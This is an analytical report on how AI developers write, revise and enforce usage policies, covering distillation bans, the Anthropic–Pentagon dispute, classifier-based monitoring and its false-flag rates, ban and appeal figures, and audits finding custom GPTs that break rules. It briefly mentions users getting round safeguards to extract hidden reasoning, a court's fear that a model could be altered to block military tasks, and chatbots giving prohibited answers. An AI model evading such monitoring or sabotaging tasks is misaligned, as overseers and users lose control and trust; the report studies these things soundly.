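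Whether Anthropic's conditions apply depends on the tool's design. If Claude only removes applicants whose income is less than three times the rent, the conditions don't apply, because the model is following a fixed rule. They may also not apply if Claude summarises each application and the landlord does the ranking. But a summary that emphasises one applicant's late payments could influence the landlord as much as a low rank would.

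OpenAI's rule on high-stakes automation would allow the ranking if the landlord reviewed it before deciding, but not if the tool automatically rejected the bottom 50 applicants. The rule would not require the landlord to tell applicants about the AI. But OpenAI also bans evaluating people "based on their social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data", with no exception for human review. A tool that judged applicants' personalities from their social media posts would clearly break this rule. It is less clear whether a history of paying rent on time counts as social behaviour.

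If the landlord ran an Apache-licensed model such as Mixtral on their own computer, the licence would not require a review or a notice, so under the licence the tool could reject all but one applicant automatically. Laws on housing discrimination and automated decisions would still apply, whichever model the landlord chose.

The applicants' protection therefore depends partly on a product that they didn't choose and may not know about. A software firm that finds Anthropic's conditions too burdensome can switch to another model, and the applicants would have no way of knowing what protections they had lost.

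### Vague wording

Davidson and colleagues complain that users often have to guess what a company's rules mean. Midjourney asks users to avoid "visually shocking or disturbing content", which could include a war photograph or a horror-film poster. OpenAI's rule on personal traits leaves the landlord unsure whether it covers an ordinary rental history. Companies have reason to write some rules broadly, because a precise list would miss new kinds of abuse and show people how to get around it. That reason is weaker for everyday uses such as tenant screening, which a company can foresee and describe.

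Anthropic's detailed definitions and exclusions are a partial answer, since the landlord can learn from them that ranking counts and a fixed income rule doesn't. But they also make the policy longer, and many users won't read it. A short policy with worked examples for common uses might help people more than a vague list or long definitions.

Davidson and colleagues also found tension between companies' rules and their products. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, although its service terms said its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating health conditions. That could easily confuse someone seeking advice about a symptom. Their similar point about Claude for Healthcare is less convincing. Anthropic treats medicine as high-risk, but hospitals can still use Claude if they have qualified reviewers.

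*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and ChatGPT in November 2025. All six made users solely responsible for the outputs, but none explained how users could control them. The company chooses the training data and adds its own instructions to each conversation, so a harmless request can produce a prohibited answer. It is reasonable to hold users responsible for publishing a defamatory answer, but much harder to justify holding them responsible for the model generating it.

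### Limits on speech and research

Developers usually write these policies without asking users to agree on the rules. Midjourney says, "We are not a democracy." Klyman argued that large companies lack the legitimacy to decide how people may use such a general technology, and that their choices mainly reflect their own legal and reputational risks. Broad bans can also stop useful work. A ban on sexual content can prevent sex workers from using a chatbot to reply to clients, and rules on illegal drugs can hinder charities that try to make drug use less dangerous.

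A company can reasonably argue that it doesn't have to help with everything that is legal. Someone who objects to OpenAI's ban on campaigning can write a speech with Claude or without AI. This argument is stronger when developers set different rules than when they all impose the same one. Open-weight models are another option, but only for people who can run one themselves or pay someone who will.

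Switching models may not solve the problem for researchers, because a study of how Claude behaves has to use Claude. Davidson and colleagues warned that bans on profiling, emotion recognition and impersonation could block work in psychology and the social sciences. For example, a psychologist might want to test whether people can tell a chatbot from a human, which requires the chatbot to conceal what it is. Davidson and colleagues proposed a standard addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight, similar to the licences universities already use for software and datasets.

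Some of the restrictions are narrower than this criticism suggests. OpenAI bans inferring people's emotions only in workplaces and educational settings, although its rule on classifying people may still apply elsewhere. Anthropic's current policy exempts aggregated or anonymised analysis from its surveillance rules. A study of the general mood in thousands of anonymous posts should therefore be acceptable, but one that infers each named participant's emotions may not be. The proposed addendum would be most useful for the second kind of study and for experiments that involve deception.

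### Bans on training other models

Most developers also restrict distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In Klyman's 2024 survey, six developers explicitly banned training models on their outputs, and 16 more banned using their models to build a competing service. The other eight had no explicit ban. By November 2025, Pandit and colleagues found such a ban in five of the six consumer services they studied, all except DeepSeek.

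OpenAI's current rule, the most detailed of those described here, bars anyone from using its models to produce or select training material for a model meant to replace or compete with OpenAI's. This includes writing practice tasks for the other model, scoring its answers, or filtering its training data. A contractor who does this work for a client breaks the rule, even if the client trains the model. Users also may not try to get round safeguards to extract the model's protected reasoning, which OpenAI keeps hidden. They can still use OpenAI's models for research, software development and benchmarking. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the new wording as a clarification of existing restrictions.

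A shop might ask a model to label 10,000 customer emails as complaints or ordinary questions, then use the labels to train a small program that sorts future emails. OpenAI would probably allow this because the program doesn't compete with ChatGPT, even though it saves the shop from paying OpenAI to sort the emails. Anthropic bans using outputs to train any AI model without its permission, so the shop would have to ask.

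OpenAI defends its rule by saying that training on its models' outputs can pass on their abilities without their safeguards. This is a real danger, because a developer could, for example, copy some of a model's hacking skill without the refusals and monitoring that limit its misuse. But the rule doesn't closely match that safety concern. It bans a competing model even if it has excellent safeguards, and it may allow a dangerous specialised model that doesn't compete with OpenAI.

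Commercial interest explains the scope better. Midjourney bans using its service to develop competing products and gives no safety reason. By contrast, Meta began letting people use Llama 3.1's outputs to improve other models in July 2024, which Klyman thought might be an attempt to gain market share. A company that has spent heavily on a model has an understandable reason to stop competitors from copying it cheaply. But such bans deprive smaller developers of a useful source of training data and make the largest companies harder to challenge.

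Pandit and colleagues consider the bans unfair to consumers because they also cover hobbyists who pose no economic threat. OpenAI's ban now focuses on substitutes, which partly addresses that objection, but Anthropic's broader ban does not. The researchers also point out that, according to their terms, five of the six services would train on users' conversations unless users opted out, yet four of those five banned users from training on the answers they received.

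## How policies are revised and who gets exceptions

New usage policies from Anthropic and OpenAI took effect eight days apart in November 2026. Both companies described much of the new wording as clarification, but some rules changed in substance. Anthropic dropped a restriction on political targeting and gave itself more freedom to act on suspicion, while OpenAI began requiring approval for police work. Some customers can also negotiate their own terms. Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on such terms early in 2026, and the dispute went to two federal courts.

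### From a problem to a published rule

According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company revises its policy every year as its models become more capable and customers give feedback. In 2026, it wanted to show how the rules apply to the longer, more independent tasks that Claude now carries out. Its staff had also seen new patterns of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance.

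User complaints can lead a developer to loosen a rule. In 2024, Anthropic banned all campaigning and lobbying with Claude because nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect elections. Users told the company that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced the ban with narrower rules against deception, disruption and voter targeting.

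New laws also influence revisions, though it is harder to trace a particular rule to a particular law. Anthropic listed "regulatory developments" among its reasons for the 2025 edition. The law firm Baker Donelson noted in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both revised their rules on professional advice that year, as California and other states were passing laws on AI in healthcare. One of those laws, on AI-generated messages to patients, had taken effect in January.

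Outsiders see little of the drafting. Anthropic says it evaluates its policy with policymakers, subject experts and civil society groups, but it announces revisions only once the text is final.

Customers then get some time to adapt. Anthropic gave them a month in 2025 and five weeks in 2026, from October 8 to November 12. OpenAI announced its latest changes on October 21 and kept the old version in force until November 20 (*We're updating our Usage Policies*, 2026). A month helps a software firm that has to add a review step to its product. OpenAI allowed no such period for its previous edition, listing October 29, 2025 as both the date of the change and the date it took effect. Anthropic offers to email customers about changes, and OpenAI has a form for requesting notifications.

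Both companies link to the previous version from the current one, so someone accused of breaking a rule in early November 2026 can check what the policy was on that day. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counted five editions of Anthropic's policy. They took effect in September 2023, on two dates in June 2024, in September 2025 and in November 2026.

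### OpenAI's changelog from 2021 to 2026

OpenAI lists its revisions in a changelog with 14 entries. Nine date from 2021 and 2022, when the company was still working out how to supervise businesses that built on its models, and only five from the four years since.

At first, OpenAI approved each application in advance. Under the earliest entry, from February 26, 2021, developers could not build tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts. Two weeks later, OpenAI added detailed requirements for individual cases. By November 2021, it had a list of uses it would almost always approve and another of uses it did not allow.

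OpenAI ended this system in two steps. From October 25, 2022, developers still had to submit their applications but no longer had to wait for a decision, as long as they followed the rules. On November 9, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped asking developers to register at all, relying instead on a mix of automated and manual monitoring to find violations.

Advance review can stop a harmful product before anyone uses it, but it is slow, and the reviewer has to rely on what the applicant says the product will do. Monitoring tracks what people actually do with the product and can cover far more people. But it starts only after people begin using the product, so some harm may happen before the company notices.

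OpenAI has also changed how specific its rules are. In February 2023, it merged its separate policies on use cases and content. In January 2024, it added guidance for particular services, and in October 2025 it moved to a single set of rules for all its products. A business that uses both ChatGPT and the API now has one list to read, but each rule has to fit very different products, which leaves more to interpretation.

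The 2026 edition brings back advance approval for a few customers. OpenAI already required it for national-security and intelligence work in 2025, and has now added law enforcement. Platforms that give other people direct access to its models also need approval. Monitoring may not cover these customers well, because a platform can have thousands of users behind one account, and an intelligence agency has good reasons not to let a company read its requests.

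OpenAI's changelog gives little detail. Its October 2026 entry mentions clearer "requirements for high-stakes uses" but doesn't describe the changes. In 2025, OpenAI required human review of automated high-stakes decisions, and it now requires review of transactions and submissions as well. The rule on professional advice became narrower. It used to ban the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional involved, which might have worried a tenant who asked ChatGPT about their own lease. It now covers people who build or offer tools that advise others.

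### Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 policies compared

The table shows five of the changes between Anthropic's last two editions.

| Subject | From September 15, 2025 | From November 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive campaigns | Rules spread across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation | One section covering political and commercial deception |
| Voter targeting | Ban on personalised targeting based on individual profiles or data | No specific ban |
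| Automated news content | High-risk, so it needed human review and disclosure | Not on the high-risk list |
| Grounds for penalties | Anthropic "learns" that a user has broken the rules | Anthropic "suspects" that a user may have broken them |
| Cruelty to models | No rule | Ban on "sustained and needless" abuse or cruelty |

Anthropic created the section on deceptive campaigns after finding that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. It acknowledges that its rules already prohibited this; the June 2024 edition, for instance, banned fake reviews, comments and media. Some of the detail is new, including a rule against planting misleading sources for search engines and AI models to draw on, which Southern (2026) highlighted in *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*. Anthropic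 also bans building or selling tools for deceptive campaigns, so a programmer who writes software for creating fake accounts breaks the rule even without posting from one.

Even clarifying a policy can affect a business. In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, Cornelißen (2026) pointed out that once a rule is explicit, a software firm's customers or its own lawyers can hold the firm to the wording.

Anthropic has loosened its political rules in each of its last two revisions. The 2024 policy banned any attempt to win support for a candidate, party or position. In 2025, the company allowed ordinary campaigning but still banned personalised targeting of voters, saying it wanted to prevent activity that was "misleading or invasive". The latest revision removes that specific ban. Anthropic says the latest change refocuses its elections section and that it has refined its political restrictions in every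 version.

The current policy still covers misleading messages but offers less protection against invasive ones. A campaign could now use Claude to write a different, truthful appeal to each voter based on their age, religion and income. The campaign would break the rules if it got this information through surveillance that Anthropic prohibits, but many campaigns already have such data or can buy it.

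The change came too late to affect the US midterm elections on November 3. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a study of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 0.002% involved requests that broke the election rules, which would be about five conversations. The low figure is reassuring about ordinary users of Anthropic's app, but a campaign writing to 100,000 voters would be more likely to use the API.

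Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 usage policies required a publisher that generated articles with Claude and posted them automatically to have a qualified person review them and to disclose the use of AI. Anthropic later revised the policy's high-risk section, saying it wanted to make the requirements clearer in areas such as health and finance. The section now covers advice to individuals and decisions about them, so it usually doesn't apply to news articles.

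That makes the category more consistent, but it removes a useful check. Suppose a local news site has Claude turn police reports into articles and post them without an editor. If the model confuses a witness with the suspect, the article could harm the witness more than a mistaken credit score would. Anthropic still bans creating misleading information about people, but that rule helps only after the error is published, while the old requirement gave an editor a chance to catch it first.

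Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) provided for penalties if the company "discovered" a violation. In the next editions, it had to "learn" of one. Now it only has to suspect that a user "may have" broken the rules. Rijo considers this change important for every customer, whatever they use Claude for. Anthropic says that most of the changes in the 2026 edition clarify existing rules.

The new wording probably describes enforcement more accurately. A developer that monitors millions of conversations usually can't be certain that a user is breaking the rules, and waiting for certainty would let some attackers finish what they were doing. Anthropic also added two milder responses, a warning and a limit on use. Warnings were in the 2023 edition but not the 2024 one. But Anthropic doesn't specify how strong a suspicion must be before it closes an account, so an innocent customer can find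 little in the policy to support their case.

The rule against cruelty to models attracted the most attention but will affect the fewest people. Anthropic means it for extreme cases in which people are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", as CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reported. It does not cover dark fiction, testing, research or swearing at Claude over a failed program. But Anthropic gave these exemptions in its announcement and not in the policy itself, so someone who reads only the policy could think the rule is much broader.

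Anthropic has explored whether its models might have welfare, meaning experiences that can go well or badly for them. In August 2025, it gave two Claude models the ability to end an abusive conversation as a last resort. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects*, noted that the company uses the same tool to enforce its new rule against cruelty to Claude and has published no figures on how often models end conversations. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* mocked the rule. Kyle Fish, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that Claude was conscious at 15% in 2025. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, and Pope Leo XIV have both rejected the idea that AI could be conscious.

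A narrow rule like this inconveniences users very little, so it can be reasonable even if the chance that Claude has experiences is small. Goa's complaint about the missing figures is harder to answer, because without them nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it reserves the rule for extreme cases.

### Exceptions to the published rules

Anthropic lets some government customers follow different rules. Under its usage policy, the company may adapt its restrictions to an agency's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges that the contract and the safeguards are adequate to limit the potential harm. This clause was in the June 2024 edition, and its wording is the same today. It does not list which restrictions are negotiable or require Anthropic to publish what it agrees to, so the public cannot tell from the policy whether a particular agency may, for example, use Claude for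 battlefield management, which the ordinary rules forbid.

OpenAI explains its exceptions in more detail and offers them more widely. It may exempt any partner, public or private, from certain restrictions after considering who the partner is, what it wants to do, which safeguards apply and what it promises. Each exemption covers only that partner and that use, and OpenAI may require written terms.

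For military, intelligence and police customers, OpenAI adds conditions from its Principles for National Security Partnerships. These customers must preserve human judgement and accountability in high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force. The principles also prohibit using OpenAI's tools for mass domestic surveillance or to evade legal obligations and oversight. The condition on human judgement leaves many questions open, including whether a commander could approve an area in which a drone then chooses its own targets for an hour, instead of approving each target.

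Ordinary businesses can also get exceptions through their contracts. OpenAI bans customers from using its models to train competing ones unless their agreement expressly permits it. Anthropic can authorise a customer to train a model on Claude's outputs, or a researcher to look for ways around its safeguards. Verified access, by contrast, doesn't change the usage policy.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

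Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company relaxed its usual terms for national-security work but kept its bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon kills without a person deciding to, and for "mass surveillance of Americans".

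Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a later court opinion to reconstruct the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on February 26.

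The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates this to February 27 and gives the legal basis as 10 USC 3252, a law on military purchasing. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

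The Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. She concluded that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on how to use AI, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

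Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from carrying out national-security tasks. Despite Anthropic's victory in California, the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department.

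On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on November 20, so the September ruling still stood.

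OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February, just as Anthropic's negotiations collapsed. OpenAI agreed to let the department use its models for all lawful purposes. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Anthropic had refused to give way on the same two subjects. OpenAI's usage policy now covers both, through principles it added in November.

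### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon mainly argues that it should not have to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) reads the September ruling as endorsing that view. There is also a democratic case for it, because Congress and the president answer to voters for what the armed forces do and Anthropic's executives do not. If each supplier set its own limits on military use, what the armed forces could do would depend on which company held the contract.

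Katsas's fear about changes to Claude reflects a practical concern for military customers. A private company that controls a hosted model might be able to disable it in the middle of an operation.

Anthropic took its position because it worried that, if the law were the only limit, the Pentagon could use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. A clause that allows "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does. Legislators wrote much of the law on surveillance when analysts had to read files one by one. An AI model could combine millions of people's purchases, movements and messages into individual profiles, possibly without breaking any of those laws. A developer may also know better than its customer how often a model makes mistakes, which matters a great deal if the model is used to select human targets.

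In court, Anthropic has focused on a narrower complaint. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the wider warning that American companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

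This is Anthropic's stronger argument. If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could have ended the contract and found another supplier. The designation went further by affecting what other companies may use in their work for the department. The Pentagon can answer that a contractor that builds Claude into a military system could bring in Anthropic's restrictions too. But that is a better reason to require contractors to disclose or remove those restrictions than to treat an American company as a security risk.

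Neither company's limits are a reliable substitute for legislation. Anthropic decides for itself which restrictions to relax for a government customer, and OpenAI can rewrite its principles. Even if Anthropic wins its appeal, the government will still be free to choose a supplier that accepts the Pentagon's terms. Congress could set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that would apply to any model the Pentagon bought.

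## Detecting violations and acting on accounts

Few customers can negotiate their terms as the Pentagon does. The published policy applies to everyone else, and the developer has to find the people who break it among millions of ordinary conversations. Software first flags possible violations, and staff review some of them.

### From a refusal to a ban

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for 500 messages from invented voters, all claiming that a local polling station has closed. The model may refuse because of its training, but the user still has an account and can try again with different wording.

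Classifiers also check the request and the answer. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular kinds of violation. Several can run at once while the conversation continues. A classifier can block an answer immediately or flag the conversation for closer review.

Companies detect known images of child sexual abuse by hash matching, which turns an uploaded image into a short code and compares it with the codes of images investigators have already catalogued. Hash matching makes few mistakes but can't find new images. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), it produced 12,614 of the 15,079 child-safety reports the company sent to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, and a classifier that looks for new images produced another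 2,018.

OpenAI also uses blocklists and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and acts on user reports, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

A developer can learn more from an account's history than from one message. A single request for a message from a fake voter might come from a teacher preparing a lesson, but the same request from 20 new accounts that share a payment card probably doesn't. Anthropic has a threat intelligence team that investigates such coordinated abuse, according to its *Election safeguards update*. It bases warnings to API customers on the level of violations across the entire account, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. A deployer can therefore get a warning because of what a small group of its users did.

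At OpenAI, staff "may review" flagged content, so a person doesn't necessarily look at every case. The company considers how serious the violation is, what the law requires and whether the user has broken the rules before. It can warn the user, limit or close the account, stop the user from sharing a particular piece of content, or hide a custom chatbot from its store.

### Why people need to check the flags

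Violations can be so rare that even a very accurate classifier is wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Anthropic studied a sample of 250,000 conversations before the midterms. In that sample, about 5.75% of US conversations in its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and 0.002%, or two in every 100,000, included requests that broke the election rules.

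Suppose a classifier catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other conversations. These rates are illustrative and do not describe any company's classifier. In 100,000 conversations, it would produce:

- about 2 true flags (95% of 2 violations)
- about 100 false flags (0.1% of 99,998 harmless conversations)

About 2% of flags are therefore correct: 1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 100). A developer that automatically banned everyone the classifier flagged would ban about 50 innocent people for every guilty one. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 50 times lower. The developer could flag only the clearest cases, but would then miss more real violations.

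When violations become more common, a larger share of the conversations a classifier flags are real violations. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations in the app were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). That was about ten times the share in the earlier sample. Anthropic said that misuse remained rare, but if it had also risen tenfold, the same classifier would have caught 19 of 20 violations in every 100,000 conversations, still with about 100 false alarms.

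Because Anthropic's 0.002% rests on only about five conversations, the true rate could easily be half or twice as high.

A service with 10 million conversations a day would get about 10,000 false flags from this classifier. At five minutes each, reviewing them by hand would take more than 100 people working full time. Developers therefore have a strong reason to run a second automated check before sending flags to human reviewers.

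A second check with the same error rates would remove nearly all the false flags if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But they are probably related, because a satirical speech that misleads one language model may well mislead another. Looking for repeated flags on an account has the same weakness. An ordinary user will rarely set off a classifier three times in a week, but a crime novelist might do so every day. A human reviewer can tell from the context that the user is writing a novel, although a reviewer with hundreds of cases will make mistakes too.

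### What the developer cannot see

Reviewers can only read what the developer has received and kept. Some business customers sign zero-retention contracts, under which the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers. A classifier can still check the text while the model is responding, but nobody at the developer can later reread a suspicious request, compare it with last week's, or piece together a campaign that someone spread over a month. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want such contracts, and most will never misuse the model, but the contracts also make it harder for the developer to notice a dishonest employee at one of these customers.

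Privacy terms also affect what the public can learn about use. In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which groups of researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations. These came only from consumer plans, not from the API or the Team and Enterprise plans. For its coding tool, Anthropic included only conversations from people who had agreed to let it train on their data. The midterm figures also come from the consumer app. Anthropic may still monitor its API, but outsiders know least about the customers who can automate thousands of requests.

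A developer may see even less when a cloud company resells its model. If the cloud company runs the model in its own data centres and manages the customer accounts, the developer may never receive the requests. It then depends on the cloud company to notice abuse and cut off the customer. Anthropic, for example, describes its hash matching as a check on the products it offers directly.

None of this monitoring reaches a downloaded model, which sends the developer no requests to check.

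### Enforcement figures

Anthropic has published regular counts of bans and appeals since it launched its Transparency Hub in February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The latest figures are far higher than any earlier ones.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
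| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The 2024 figures come from Anthropic (2025). Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025. Anthropic reported the ban total for late 2025 in January, and *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on the developers' site dev.to, quotes the appeals figures from the same page.

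Anthropic does not explain why bans rose almost eightfold in the latest half-year. It doesn't separate bans for trying to write malware from bans for signing up in an unsupported country or using automated tools to open accounts in bulk. A wave of fake sign-ups could produce millions of bans without any change in how people use Claude. Anthropic's explanation of the figures mentioned only usage policy violations in August 2025, but by January 2026 it also mentioned the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. If Anthropic started counting more kinds of ban, that could explain part of the increase during 2025, but not the much larger one that followed.

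Anthropic's ban totals leave out warnings and temporary limits, and the company does not say how many bans a person reviewed before they took effect. One person can open many accounts, so 11.4 million bans may represent far fewer people. The figures don't measure how much abuse Anthropic missed.

OpenAI publishes less about its enforcement worldwide. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government requests and child-safety reports but no totals for bans or appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, requires more detail about users in Europe, but the resulting data are hard to interpret. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company includes warnings in its count of service suspensions, so that count doesn't show how many people lost access. OpenAI also counts two actions when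 it removes a post and closes the author's account.

The European reports also cover only some products. OpenAI's includes ChatGPT, its search feature, custom chatbots, a developer forum and the first version of Sora. Anthropic's covers only the features of its Claude.ai service that fall under the law. Comparing the two companies means comparing different products, rules and ways of counting.

### Wrongful bans and weak appeals

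Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 0.4% of the total, but this share doesn't measure how often it banned accounts by mistake. More than 96% of bans were never appealed. Someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to contest each ban, while an innocent user may not know how to appeal or may move to another service. Anthropic may also have restored some accounts out of leniency. Appeals succeeded about three times as often as in the previous half-year, so the increase in bans may have affected more innocent users.

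A banned Claude user has to log in with the blocked account to reach the appeal form. Anthropic has warned that replies are taking longer than usual because of a recent launch and more email. Banned users with consumer accounts can still log in to export their data, though Anthropic may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation.

Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, including members whose own accounts are in good standing. Members can ask for a review, but the business may lose a tool its staff use all day while they wait. The dev.to post warns that access, appeals and billing may not stay in sync during a hold.

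OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support service. It says it "may" tell users the details and reasons for a decision, but doesn't commit to doing so. Someone who doesn't know which conversation caused a ban can do little more than deny breaking the rules.

Users have complained on OpenAI's community forum about account bans and denied appeals. In a thread titled *Account Deactivated*, one asked why the company was denying appeals without explanation after a bug had closed accounts. A reply confirmed that a "known issue" had incorrectly deactivated some accounts and told people who were still locked out to open a support ticket. In *Pro 5x account deactivated on 2026/06/26*, a paying user reported that OpenAI had given no specific reason for the ban, upheld it automatically, and later rejected the appeal by wrongly claiming that more than 180 days had passed. In *Account Deactivated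 by Glitched Fraud System Post-Incident*, a developer whose appeal had been denied in an "AI-assisted support" message blamed a fault in OpenAI's coding tool for sending repeated requests.

The two individual complaints give only the users' side, and a banned user has a reason to leave things out. But the confirmed fault shows that some people lost their accounts despite doing nothing wrong. An appeal helps them only if someone looks at the evidence afresh. If another automated system decides the appeal from the same signals, it is likely to repeat the mistake.

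Developers have a reason to keep some details secret, because a full explanation would help abusers avoid detection. They could still name the broken rule and the date of the conversation without revealing how they found the violation. Users in the EU have somewhat stronger rights. They can challenge certain moderation decisions through a company's internal complaints process, and EU law also provides for settling disputes out of court.

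### Audits of custom chatbots

Outsiders can't check private conversations for abuse a developer has missed, but they can test publicly available products. OpenAI lets people build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, by adding instructions, files and connections to other services. Creators can publish them in the GPT Store after a review that combines automated and manual checks.

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested 782 GPTs that dealt with romance, cybersecurity or academic work. OpenAI's rules at the time banned GPTs that fostered romantic companionship, produced malware or helped students cheat, yet a search of the GPT Store for "girlfriend" returned many results.

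The researchers' software found GPTs in the store, wrote prompts to fit each one's description and the relevant rule, and recorded the answers. The prompts made direct requests and didn't try to trick the chatbots into breaking the rules. A language model then judged whether each answer violated OpenAI's policy. Its verdicts had an F1 score of 0.975 when compared with human ones. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that were violations with the share of violations that the model caught, and its maximum is 1.

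Researchers found that 58.7% of the GPTs they tested gave at least one answer that broke OpenAI's rules. They chose three sensitive areas and counted a GPT as non-compliant after a single bad answer, so the figure does not mean that most GPTs in the store are harmful or that more than half of all answers break the rules. OpenAI has since replaced the rules they used, and the models behind these GPTs are now old.

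Rodriguez and colleagues also ran their tests on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the models underlying the GPTs. Most of the violations came from these models' behaviour, which customisation tended to make worse. The researchers reported the violations to OpenAI, and some of the GPTs were removed from the store as a result, according to the OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (2026). But removing an essay-writing GPT achieves little if a student can get the same essay from ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI would have to change the model's behaviour or reconsider the rule.

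A much larger search, *GPTracker* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), found a far smaller share of offending GPTs. The researchers collected 755,297 GPTs over eight months and recorded 28,464 conversation flows with GPTs. They used a language model to score the GPTs for misuse, had people review the results, and identified 2,051 misused GPTs across ten forbidden scenarios, less than 0.3% of the collection. They could have missed some that looked harmless from the outside, because they had far fewer conversations than GPTs. The two studies also measured different things, since Shen and colleagues searched the store for misused GPTs while Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether GPTs in sensitive areas would break a rule when asked to.

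Reviewers can find some problems without talking to a chatbot. *Do No Harm?* (2026) examined 170 medical GPTs that could exchange data with outside services, and found that only 73 (43%) had a privacy policy that users could open. Seven linked to an unrelated policy. Someone who describes their symptoms to one of these chatbots may be unable to find out what the outside company does with the information. It also found major gaps in the 38 policies whose text could be extracted and analysed. Judging whether a chatbot's answer counts as romantic companionship can be difficult, but a simple program could check that a privacy policy link works before a GPT goes on sale or into the store.

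## Handling complaints from victims, users and researchers

Developers learn about some misuse only when someone outside the company complains. That person may be a victim who has found a fake nude picture of herself, a user who got a dangerous answer, or a researcher who has found a way around the safeguards. Developers decide for themselves how to handle most complaints, but US law sets rules for child sexual abuse material and intimate images.

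### From a complaint to an outcome

The easiest way to complain is usually a button beside the model's answer. The button can send the developer the conversation with the complaint, so staff can see what the user asked for. Anthropic has a thumbs-down button for this and also takes reports of harmful outputs by email.

A victim who has never used the product can't report harm through a button inside it. For example, a woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself on a social network may have no account with the company whose model produced it, and may not know which company that was. She needs a form or an email address that anyone can use. The developer may have only a copy of the picture to investigate.

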